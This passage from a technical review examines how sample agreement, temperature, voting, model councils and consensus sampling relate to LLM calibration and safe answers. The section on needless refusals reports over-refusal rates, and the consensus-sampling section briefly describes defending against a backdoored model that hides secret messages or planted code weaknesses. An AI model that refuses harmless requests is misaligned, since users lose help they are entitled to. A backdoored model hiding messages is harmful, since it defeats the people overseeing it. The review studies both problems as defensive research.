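In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) measured both the agreement between a model's samples and the confidence it stated. They asked an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model 296 questions about future news events, ten times at each of ten temperatures. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to about 1.6, the average agreement rate fell from 66% to 30%, while stated confidence stayed near 50% and accuracy near 37%. A developer could therefore have reported 66%, 50% or 30% confidence, depending on the temperature and the measure, in answers that were right about equally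 often.

A larger model from the same family stated almost the same confidence when it had to answer without reasoning. Its stated confidence seems to depend mostly on the question and very little on how the reasoning went.

### Why lower temperatures make agreement overconfident

Agreement is naturally well calibrated in one setting. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. When these models answered in a word or a sentence at temperature 1, their agreement rates matched their accuracy well.

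Nakkiran and colleagues propose that base models become calibrated through the way they learn. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability to other answers would improve its predictions, so training should already have made that change. This works only if the model can estimate how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. With chain-of-thought reasoning it often can't, because the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't written yet. They prove part of this argument and conjecture the rest. Their experiments are consistent with it, since calibration broke down with chain-of-thought and also after reinforcement learning had turned the base models into assistants.

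If agreement is calibrated at temperature 1, it is too high at every lower temperature. Suppose each question has two possible one-word answers, and the model gives its favorite 70% of the time and is right 70% of the time. The formula for two answers given earlier then produces these figures:

| Temperature | Agreement rate | Accuracy of the most common answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
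| 0.5 | 84% | 70% | 14 points |
| 0.25 | 97% | 70% | 27 points |
| 0 | 100% | 70% | 30 points |

At temperature 0 the model appears certain of every answer, so its ECE equals its error rate. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found that models grading other models' answers were also worst calibrated at temperature 0, and most were best calibrated near 0.7. Even with several samples per question, agreement was too high in the Llama models and too low in two Qwen models, so a correction that suits one model may worsen another's calibration.

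### Temperature scaling

*Temperature scaling* uses the same formula as sampling temperature, but to correct a model's reported confidence. A developer finds the temperature T at which the model's probabilities best fit a set of questions with known answers, then reports the rescaled probabilities as confidence. Suppose a model gives its chosen option a probability of 95% on two-option questions but is right only 81% of the time. Its odds are 19 to 1. At T = 2 they become √19 to 1, or about 4.4 to 1, which is a probability of 81%. The same option still ranks first, so the user gets the same answer with a more accurate confidence estimate.

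Sampling temperature, by contrast, changes which answers the model produces. Sampling and calibration often call for opposite changes to T. Calibrating an overconfident model requires a T above 1, while a developer who wants repeatable answers samples at a T below 1. A system can do both by picking the answer greedily and computing its confidence at T = 2.

In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026), Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues fitted a temperature on questions with known answers, then drew ten responses per question at that temperature and measured how much they agreed in meaning. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. Agreement was generally better calibrated at the fitted temperature than at the usual fixed choices of 0.5 and 1.

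The fitted temperature also separated right answers from wrong ones better. The measure, which Tan and colleagues also used, was *AUROC*, or how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one (0.5 is guessing). For Qwen 2.5 7B on questions about a supplied passage, AUROC was 0.57 at temperature 1, 0.67 at temperature 0.5 and 0.78 at the fitted temperature. On trivia, the fitted temperature was only slightly better than temperature 0.5, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.83. In each case the fitting questions came from the same dataset as the test questions, so a health chatbot would probably need to be fitted on health questions with known answers.

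Rescaling can't restore information that the probabilities no longer contain. If a model assigns 99.9% to right and wrong answers alike, dividing the scores lowers both probabilities by the same amount. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found that many models trained to follow instructions put nearly all of their probability on one option, whether or not it was right. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 mostly avoided this, but gpt-oss and Magistral did not.

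### Does the wording show the disagreement?

A user can sometimes discover a model's uncertainty by asking the same question twice. Suppose a model answers "safe" in 70% of samples and "dangerous" in 30%. If each reply is a single sample, two replies will conflict 42% of the time. If each reply is the majority vote of 11 samples, they will conflict 14% of the time, and with greedy decoding almost never. Voting and greedy decoding leave the model as uncertain as before but make that uncertainty harder to detect by asking again.

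Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that the wording of a single reply should convey the same information. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" would mean that it might well give a conflicting one. They call this *faithful uncertainty*. It should be easier to achieve than perfect accuracy, because the wording has to match the model's own distribution of answers, not the facts.

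By default, how decisively a model words a claim is a poor guide to how often its other responses support that claim. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested 16 models on 10 datasets. They compared a judge model's rating of how decisively each claim was worded with the share of 20 other responses that supported it. A flat assertion that only 40% of the other responses support would score 0.4 out of 1. Asking models to express uncertainty helped a little. Prompts that told them to first reflect on their confidence raised scores by up to 61%.

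The 20 comparison responses came from beam search, which looks for likely texts instead of drawing them at random, so the scores don't measure exactly what a user would see by asking again. The models are also old, and include GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Training works better than prompting. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) began with three models that scored 0.52 or 0.53 on a similar scale, where 0.5 means that the wording has no relation to how much the answers vary. For each training question, they sampled ten responses, measured how far they agreed, and added a matching phrase to each. An answer with 40% to 55% agreement was described as "possible", and one with 80% to 90% as "very likely". After training on these examples, the models scored 0.71 to 0.79. Accuracy fell by no more than 3.6 points in tests of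 the largest model.

The improvement didn't depend on the decoding rule. The largest model scored 0.78 with greedy decoding, 0.76 with ordinary sampling and 0.80 with top-p. A system can therefore show one repeatable answer and still indicate that other samples would have disagreed. The wording of the hedges needs some work, though, because most users would prefer "I don't know" to what the model produced. On questions about obscure facts, about a third of its answers came with the hedge "impossible", such as saying it is impossible that a named person directed a film.

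If a model gives the same wrong dose in all ten samples, a faithful answer would state that dose with dangerous certainty. Wording calibrated to accuracy should be more cautious if the model often makes such errors, so the two goals conflict here. Liu and colleagues found that methods for matching confidence to accuracy could make the wording a worse guide to how much the answers vary. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes another approach that rewards a model during training for both correctness and agreement between samples. This changes how often the model gives each answer as well as how it describes its confidence.

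### How much agreement is worth on hard questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is the most detailed test of agreement as a confidence signal. For a course assignment, 53 computer science graduate students ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, on test questions. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test that Bahuguna used, and AIME, a math competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The students drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1, for a total of 265,000. Several students often ran the same question, so the data contain 5,300 entries on 394 questions.

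Ding computed the rank correlation between the agreement rate and whether the most common answer was right. A value of 1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 would be none. Across 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, the correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. They were mostly higher on AIME, probably because samples rarely land on the same wrong number out of a thousand by accident. On GPQA, which has four options, the results were as follows:

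| | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini, chain-of-thought | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement rate | 76% | 82% | 79% | 89% |
| Accuracy of the most common answer | 40% | 52% | 58% | 48% |
| Rank correlation | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| ECE | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Entries with at least 80% agreement | 50% | 62% | 59% | 77% |
| Share of those that were wrong | 50% | 36% | 28% | 48% |

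GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other the most, and its calibration was the worst. Its expected calibration error of 0.41 equals its average agreement minus its accuracy, so the miscalibration was essentially all overconfidence.

Answering only when at least 80% of the samples agree would protect users much less with GPT-4.1 than with the mini model using chain-of-thought. For every 100 entries, GPT-4.1 would give about 40 right answers and 37 wrong ones and decline 23, which would stop only 15 of its 52 errors. The mini model would give about 42 right answers and 17 wrong ones and decline 41, which would stop about 25 of its 42 errors.

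Many of these errors recurred across students, even though the students wrote their own prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried the question. "Confidently wrong" here means that at least 80% of the samples agreed and at most 30% were right.

Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions and checked whether the model still chose the same content. GPT-4.1 chose the same content in every order on 56% of the questions, and mini on 35%. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. Fifty samples of one prompt have the options in the same order, so they can agree because the model is biased toward a position.

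### Errors shared across providers

Ding also drew ten samples per question from three Claude models on 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, with an average agreement rate of 94%, but its most common answer was right on 58% of the questions, compared with 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. That gap is only two or three questions, so it doesn't show that Sonnet is better at science. A more worrying result is that Opus was wrong 36% of the time when at least 80% of its samples agreed, compared with 20% for Sonnet.

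GPT-4.1 and the Claude models also made some of the same mistakes. For the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, Ding counted how often they chose the same wrong option. The last column shows how often this would happen by chance, given how often each model picks each wrong option.

| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
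| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The Opus result could plausibly be chance, but the other two are hard to explain that way. The shared wrong answers also tended to have high agreement within each model. Some of these may not be errors, since a wrong answer key would produce the same pattern as a shared misconception. All four models missed 6 of the 46 questions they had in common, and on one of those 6, every model chose D while the answer key gave B.

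### How far the audit's results carry over

The students may have shared code, and nobody recorded which model versions they used. Ding therefore repeated the comparison of GPT-4.1 and mini on 48 questions, using recorded model versions. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement (89% against 82%) with the same accuracy (48%). The differences in ECE and rank correlation were in the same direction as before but too small to be conclusive. Ding also chose the main comparisons after earlier analyses of the data, so their p-values are weaker evidence than usual.

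GPT-4.1 is well behind today's models, and the main audit included no models trained to reason. The questions were also very hard for the models tested. On a test where a model is right 95% of the time, most unanimous answers will be right even if agreement is unrelated to correctness. The 48% is therefore a reason for caution on hard questions, but it doesn't estimate how often unanimous answers are wrong in ordinary use.

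Müller and colleagues reached a much more favorable conclusion from an even larger experiment, with 685,000 responses from up to 20 open models on seven science and math datasets. Of the methods they compared for long answers, only agreement was well calibrated, while P(True) and stated confidence failed.

Differences in method may explain much of the conflict with Ding. Müller and colleagues had the models reason at length, the condition that also gave Ding's best calibration. On multiple-choice tests, they asked about each option separately, so a model could earn credit for consistently rejecting options that were easy to rule out. They also summarized calibration partly by the correlation between agreement and accuracy, which can be high even when accuracy is well below agreement at every level. A developer can't safely rely on either result and would have to measure agreement using the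 model, prompt and temperature that users will get.

### Choosing an answer or deciding whether to give one

A system that samples ten answers to a question can return the most common one, or it can use the disagreement among them to decide whether to answer at all. Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, compared these two uses with seven open models and five medical datasets. They registered their plan publicly before running the study.

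Voting over ten samples changed accuracy by 0.15 percentage points. More elaborate prompts did little better. Of 176 comparisons with a plain prompt, 52 showed a significant improvement and 54 a significant decline. Disagreement among the ten samples was more useful. The researchers report how well it detected errors on four of the datasets, and how much accuracy rose when the system declined the half of the questions with the least agreement:

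| Dataset | AUROC for detecting errors | Gain in accuracy on the questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| LongHealth (long patient records) | 0.73 | 10.2 points |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 0.69 | 10.3 points |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 0.58 | 4.9 points |
| MIMIC-IV-ED (where emergency patients go next) | 0.56 | 4.3 points |

Disagreement among samples was most useful for detecting wrong answers when the errors varied from sample to sample. On LongHealth, the samples agreed 94% of the time when the answer was right and 77% when it was wrong. On MIMIC-IV-ED the figures were 83% and 79%, so disagreement did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Eryılmaz and colleagues conclude that disagreement can help triage answers, but its absence never proves an answer correct, because the model can repeat a confident error in every sample.

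These gains are modest given that, as with Mehta's filter, they require leaving questions unanswered. Out of every 100 questions, 50 go unanswered. A gain of 10.2 points on the other 50 means about five fewer wrong answers than random abstention would leave, and a gain of 4.3 points means about two fewer.

The share of right answers a model has to withhold rises steeply as the target for errors gets stricter. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut errors to 5%, it has to withhold 52% of its right answers, so the user sees only about 36 of the 75 right answers per 100 questions. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still withholds about 28%. That share falls below 5% only when AUROC reaches about 0.95.

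Better calibration alone doesn't improve the choice of which answers to withhold. Sarfati and colleagues trained a small classifier on their forecasting model's internal activity to estimate whether each answer was right. Its percentages were more accurate than the model's stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.044 instead of 0.093. But it was no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.756 compared with 0.758.

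Stated confidence is sometimes a better filter than agreement between samples. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested two models on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other, while agreement with three extra samples had 0.765 and 0.790. These figures are rough because the models made only nine and eight errors, and three samples give a coarse measure of agreement. Rewording the request for a confidence score also moved 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding found that agreement did slightly better than stated confidence, but the margins of error were too wide to show which was better.

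A system can use the same samples to choose an answer and to decide whether to abstain. For example, it can draw ten answers, return the most common one if at least eight agree, and otherwise refer the question to a person. If the system lowers the temperature for a serious question, more answers will pass this test without being any more likely to be right. The system could instead measure agreement near temperature 1 and show a greedy answer, but it would have to check that the greedy answer matches the most common one.

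Agreement can also save computation. In Ding's data, stopping once the samples reached a consensus used 60% fewer samples than always drawing 50, with the same error rate. But a simulated system that passed low-agreement questions from a cheaper model to the larger GPT-4.1 got at most 36% of the GPQA questions right, while GPT-4.1 mini alone got 40%. Abstention fails in the same way if the person or model that takes over is no better at those questions.

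## Is agreement between several models safer than agreement within one?

If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, only something outside the model can expose the error. A second model may expose it if different training has left it with different mistakes, but models share many mistakes, even when competing companies built them. Pooling several models' answers usually does less harm than relying on an average model from the group, but often no less than relying on the best one.

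### What a second model adds

Take model B again, which always gives a harmful answer to the same 10 of 100 questions. Suppose a second model, C, also always gives harmful answers to 10 questions, and that the two models' answers match whenever both are harmful. The system answers only when the models agree and refers every other question to a person.

If C's ten questions are unrelated to B's, the two sets overlap on one question on average. The system then shows one harmful answer instead of ten and refers 18 questions. If the sets share six questions, the system shows six harmful answers and refers eight questions. If they share all ten, it shows ten harmful answers and refers none. The models then agree on everything, so a developer who looked only at agreement would be most reassured when the system shows the most harmful answers.

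### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
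|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. On Helm, agreement on errors was about 2 points higher when two models had the same developer, and about 5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy. In the most extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

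Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Wrong answer keys also inflate the figures, because models that agree on the correct answer are counted as sharing a mistake. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, cite an estimate that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the exam collection behind both leaderboards, contain errors. Wrong keys distort the figures most for accurate models, which make few real errors, and this may explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors.

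Nananukul and Kejriwal had the same problem when they gave 3,076 medical questions to twelve models from six companies at temperature 0. The average error rate was about 18%. If the errors were independent, all twelve models would miss about one question in a billion. They all missed 107, and on 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same wrong answer. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, checked the answer keys and judged 65 of the 107 wrong, outdated or ambiguous. That still leaves about 40 questions on which no vote among the twelve could have produced the right answer. This fits Ding's finding that confident errors recur across providers.

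### Votes between models

A vote among all twelve models was right 88.0% of the time and cost ten times as much as the best single model, which was right 88.3% of the time. Even the best possible committee, which Nananukul and Kejriwal picked after seeing the results, reached only 89.4%. Weaker models can outvote a strong one on questions that it alone gets right.

*PersianMedQA* (2025), a benchmark of medical questions in Persian and English, appears to show that votes work better when they mix model families:

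| Models voting | Average member | Best member | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT models | 70.4% | 83.1% | 80.3% |
| Three Google models | 72.8% | 82.4% | 79.5% |
| Three Claude models | 68.4% | 77.8% | 77.7% |
| Five open-weight models | 67.9% | 70.4% | 73.7% |

Only the open-weight group's vote clearly beat its best member. The paper attributes this to diversity, but the members of that group were also about equally good, while each of the other groups combined a strong model with much weaker ones. Voting beat the average member by 10 points in the GPT group and by 6 in the open-weight group. The table is therefore better evidence for choosing models of similar strength than for mixing model families.

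These experiments measured accuracy but not harm. Wind and colleagues measured both, using their radiology questions to test four groups of three models. When the models received only the question, the groups' votes produced high-risk errors on 4.5% to 9.5% of questions, compared with an average of 12.0% for the study's 34 single models. Across all the conditions tested, however, the votes did slightly worse on average than each group's best model.

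Many of the wrong votes were unanimous. A group of three large models, from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, was wrong on 14.5% of questions, and on 7.0% all three chose the same wrong option. For three sizes of Qwen, the figures were 20.0% and 7.5%. Nearly half of the first group's wrong votes were therefore unanimous, a larger share than for Qwen, although this comparison rests on only 29 and 40 wrong votes. On one question about a child's brain scan, all 34 models were wrong, and 33 of them chose an option that the radiologist had marked as high-risk.

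### Councils and reviewers

Models can also read and revise each other's answers. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested three councils of four models on 100 written eye cases. Each model first gave a diagnosis and a management plan. All four then ranked the anonymized answers, and one model, the chair, wrote a final answer from the answers and reviews. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, compared each answer with an expert's reasoning and decided whether the answer could harm the patient.

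| Council | Harmful answers, average member | Harmful answers, council |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship commercial models | 22.5% | 10.0% |
| Fast commercial models | 31.8% | 16.0% |
| Open-weight models | 38.5% | 22.0% |

These are some of the largest reductions in harm from any way of combining answers. But a hospital wouldn't consider the average member as the alternative to a council. GPT-5.2, a member of the fast council, gave harmful answers about 7 points less often on its own than the council did. The study also included no council of four copies of one model, so the gains could have come from the extra rounds of review instead of from mixing models from different companies.

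Misaghi and colleagues suggest that councils may remove dangerous recommendations but sometimes leave out relevant findings. Harm involving a bad recommendation fell from about 17% of single models' answers to 6% of councils' answers, while harm from omission alone fell from about 14% to 10%. Because harm from omission fell proportionally less, it made up 60% of the councils' harmful answers, compared with 45% for single models.

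*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of a second model. Its benchmark has 100 cases based on real requests from primary care doctors to specialists, and physicians rated 4,249 possible actions. Single models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

With the final reviewer and the number of steps held fixed, the score rose by 2.6 points when the reviewer checked another model's answer instead of its own. The score is a severity-weighted F1, which rewards a plan for including appropriate actions and avoiding inappropriate ones, so it doesn't measure how often plans cause harm. The final reviewer mattered more than the mix of models, and some teams of models did worse than the best model alone. Comparable tests on legal questions are hard to find.

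Most of the severe errors in NOHARM are omissions. This gives a reviewer an advantage over a vote, because a reviewer can add a test or warning that only one model mentioned.

### Consensus sampling

Agreement is better suited to the opposite danger, an answer that one bad model would give and the others would not. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use it to limit the influence of untrustworthy models without knowing which ones they are. Their main concern is hidden harm, such as a secret message in an image or a planted weakness in a program, which no inspection of the output may reveal. The developer chooses how many of the k models to rely on as safe, s, and how many attempts to allow, R. The algorithm then works as follows:

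1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives exactly that answer, and sort these from smallest, p₍₁₎(y), to largest, p₍ₖ₎(y).
3. Accept the answer with probability

$$\frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{(i)}(y)}$$

4. If the answer is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

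The fraction is the mean of the s smallest probabilities divided by the mean of all k. It is close to 1 when the models give the answer about equally often, and close to 0 when only a few of them give it.

Suppose a user asks about two drugs that are dangerous together, with k = 3 and s = 2. The third model is the bad one:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Chance of drawing it | Chance of accepting it once drawn |
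|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ask a pharmacist first" | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 40% | 87.5% |
| "Don't combine them" | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.2 | 43% | 80% |
| "Safe to combine" | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 17% | 3% |

For the dangerous answer, the two smallest probabilities average 0.005 and all three average 0.17, so the algorithm accepts it about 3% of the times it is sampled. For "ask a pharmacist first", the averages are 0.35 and 0.4, so the acceptance rate is 87.5%. Each round has a 70% chance of producing an accepted answer. With R = 3, the user gets the dangerous answer 0.7% of the time and no answer 2.7% of the time. Picking a model at random would give the dangerous answer 17% of the time.

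### What the guarantee requires

Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In the example, this is 3 × 0.005, or 1.5%. In each round, the chance of drawing and accepting an answer equals the mean of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it, which can't be higher than its mean probability among the s safest models. Model 3's probability of the dangerous answer could therefore rise from 0.5 to 1 without making that answer more likely to be drawn and accepted in a given round. The proof works for any set of unsafe answers, so nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance.

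The guarantee is only as good as the s safest models. If all three models gave "safe to combine" a probability of 0.9, the algorithm would accept it every time it came up. Consensus sampling therefore fails when models share an error, as voting does. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about jailbreaks, which often work on many models at once. They expect the method to be more useful against a backdoor planted in one model.

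The system also needs each model's probability for any candidate answer, which commercial interfaces often don't provide. If a model reasons before it answers, many lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer, so even a developer with full access might have to estimate the probability from samples.

Finally, the safe models have to overlap. The *overlap* between two models is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities. With k = 3, s = 2 and an overlap of 0.2 between the safe models, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9^R. Models can overlap a lot on short answers but rarely do on long texts. If each safe model has 100 equally likely wordings for the same advice and they share ten, the overlap is 0.1, and the system could abstain up to 60% of the time with R = 10. A larger R reduces abstention but loosens the limit on risk.

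Lower temperatures can also eliminate overlap between the models. If the answers in the table were single tokens, the three models would give three different answers at temperature 0, each with probability 1, so the system would always abstain.

Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on synthetic data and images, not on advice. In the image test, one of three sources hid a fictitious credit card number in every picture. The algorithm returned none of these pictures in 30 trials at any setting, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. This was an easy case because the two safe sources were the same model and so overlapped completely.

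### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) presents a variant called Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. It records the answers it rejects and, after R rejections, shortlists up to s of them that had the highest chances of acceptance. For each shortlisted answer, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models assign to it, and it returns the answer with the highest total.

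This adds a second term to the limit on risk, equal to the chance that all R rounds fail multiplied by the chance that the final step returns an unsafe answer. The paper treats this term as negligible when R is large, but a large R also raises the first term. It reports that the variant was more robust and more useful than the original in experiments.

The drug example shows the risk of always answering. The dangerous answer makes up 17% of the draws but 55% of the rejections, because the algorithm is designed to reject it. Returning a rejected answer after three failures therefore raises the chance of the dangerous answer from 0.7% to between 1.1% and 1.7%, depending on how the system breaks ties. When overlap is low, as with long advice, most of the answers returned could be rejected ones. The original algorithm would have let the system refer those questions to a person.

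## What do more uniform answers cost in helpfulness and variety?

When a question has one right answer, making answers more uniform usually makes them only slightly less helpful, and sometimes makes them more helpful. The losses are larger when a question has several good answers, or when very many people ask it and all get the same reply. It is less clear how much variety would be lost, because a model's sampled answers may already be very similar.

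### Helpfulness, length and hedging

Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 1 in seven models. On the chat benchmarks, they drew 16 answers per prompt and had judge models score them. AlpacaEval consists mostly of fairly easy requests, Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems, and WildBench has 1,024 difficult tasks from real users. Each cell gives the greedy score first and the average sampled score second:

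| Test | Llama 3 8B | Yi 1.5 6B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 26.8 / 29.2 | 17.5 / 18.0 | 18.2 / 19.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 23.5 / 18.4 | 13.7 / 11.8 | 23.7 / 16.1 |
| WildBench, information and advice | 39.0 / 37.4 | 32.5 / 30.2 | 40.3 / 32.2 |
| WildBench, creative tasks | 42.2 / 42.4 | 32.1 / 32.1 | 39.6 / 31.4 |

Greedy decoding did better on WildBench's advice tasks in all three models, though for Llama and Yi the gap was only slightly larger than the usual spread between sampled runs. Sampling did better on AlpacaEval in six of the seven models, by at most 2.4 points. Song and colleagues suggest that this is because AlpacaEval's questions are easier and half of them seek information, but the WildBench advice scores are evidence against the second reason.

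All seven models are old. The researchers also sampled without top-p, which lets in unlikely tokens that many deployed systems would cut off, so the comparison probably overstates the advantage of greedy decoding. Some newer models are less sensitive to temperature. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) found that two Gemma 4 models did about equally well on mechanics problems at every temperature from 0 to 1, while the success rate of ministral-3:14b fell from 54% to 42%.

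No single temperature is best for everything. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four models followed instructions best at intermediate temperatures. In *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization* (2024), Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues trained an extra layer to choose the temperature for each prompt or token. This method beat every fixed temperature across a range of tasks, including story writing and math.

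Answer length and hedging change little with decoding settings. Greedy answers on AlpacaEval were shorter than sampled ones in six of the seven models Song and colleagues tested, by 3% for GPT-4-Turbo and 13% for Mistral 7B. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026) compared temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 in 199 meeting situations and found no detectable effect on how often a model used empathetic or hedging words. Meetings are very different from medical advice, but the result is consistent with Sarfati and colleagues' finding that stated confidence barely changes with temperature.

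None of these experiments tested voting, and results from greedy decoding are a poor substitute for voting results. Qwen2 7B answered one grade-school math problem correctly with greedy decoding but got it wrong in 89% of 128 samples. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding improved chatbots' scores in Wu and colleagues' tests, but researchers who test voting seldom report helpfulness, refusals or hedging.

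Variety helps most when something can pick out the best answer, which requires answers that differ. With greedy decoding, Llama 3 8B solved 67.6% of the GSM8K math problems and GPT-4-Turbo solved 84.5%. When a reward model chose among eight of Llama's samples, Llama solved more problems than GPT-4-Turbo.

### Needless refusals

Models sometimes refuse harmless questions that look like harmful ones. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 1,300 requests that a model should refuse and 1,350 that it should answer. On the largest of their three datasets, Qwen2.5-7B with greedy decoding refused 75.6% of the harmful requests and answered 94.0% of the harmless ones. With sampling at temperature 2, it refused 73.2% and answered 94.8%. Greedy decoding therefore refused more of the harmful requests but also slightly more of the harmless ones.

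The paper's own method starts a greedy answer and compares the opening words with a list of known refusals. If they match, it finishes the greedy answer. Otherwise, it discards the text and samples a new answer. Compared with plain sampling at temperature 2, the method's refusal rate on harmful requests was 0.4 to 10.9 percentage points higher, and its answer rate on harmless requests was 0.2 to 8.1 points lower. Harmless requests were answered less often partly because the model can refuse them in either the greedy opening or the sample.

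Temperature 2 is far higher than normal. At temperature 1, Llama 3.1 8B treated requests correctly about as often with the method as without it, and the differences were 0.15 points or less.

Steering a model toward caution can reduce its helpfulness far more than making it repeatable does. SafeDecoding, an earlier method, uses a second model with extra safety training to steer the first two tokens of an answer. When Howard and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, SafeDecoding refused 93% of the harmful requests in the largest dataset, compared with 76% for their own method. But it answered only 71% of the harmless ones, compared with 92% for theirs. On JailbreakBench, a smaller dataset, it answered 34% of the harmless requests, compared with 86%.

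Averages also don't show what happens to an individual. Suppose a model refuses someone's harmless question in 70% of samples. With ordinary sampling, a person who asks three times has a 66% chance of getting at least one answer. If the system instead takes a vote of 11 samples on each attempt, that chance falls to 22%. With greedy decoding, the model refuses almost every time unless the person rewords the question.

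### Questions with several good answers

Suppose a man has chest pain after moving furniture. When he asks for the cause, a model names a strained muscle in 70% of samples, acid reflux in 20%, and a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, in 10%. The tear is the least likely of the three but by far the most dangerous. If the system draws 11 samples and takes a vote, at least one sample will mention the tear 69% of the time, but the vote will almost always return the strained muscle. The system therefore usually generates the warning and then discards it. Showing a single sample wouldn't solve this, because nine in ten people wouldn't see the warning.

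The result depends on which question the samples answer. The single answer to "What is the most likely cause?" may well be a strained muscle. But "What should a doctor rule out?" has several answers. If each sample lists them all, the tear may appear on nearly every list, and a separate vote on each item will then keep it. Answers can therefore be uniform and still include several possibilities.

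Some questions have several good answers because people want different things. Suppose two cancer treatments offer the same chance of survival, but the first causes incontinence more often and the second causes bowel problems more often. If the model recommends the first in 60% of samples, a majority vote over 11 samples recommends it to about 75% of patients, including about 75% of those who would mind incontinence most. Giving each patient a single sample doesn't match treatments to preferences either, because chance determines which 40% are recommended the second treatment. A better answer describes both treatments and includes a question about which side effects matter more to the patient.

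The same applies to contested legal questions. Suppose courts disagree about whether a clause in a lease is enforceable, and 65% of a model's samples follow the more common view. Taking the majority answer would leave out the other view and make an open question look settled. A tenant who is about to withhold rent needs to know that the local court might take the other view. Disagreement between samples can help identify such cases, but it doesn't show whether the law is unsettled or the model doesn't know it.

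A judge model that chooses among the samples has trouble with these questions too. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 31,250 human ratings and preferences for answers to open-ended questions, with 25 people assessing each item. Judge and reward models matched the human ratings less well when people disagreed, even though the answers were of similar overall quality. A system that always returns the judge's favorite may suit some users' tastes much better than others'.

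### One answer for a million people

Suppose a million people ask the same question, which has one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The number who get the wrong answer depends on how often the model gives it and on the decoding rule:

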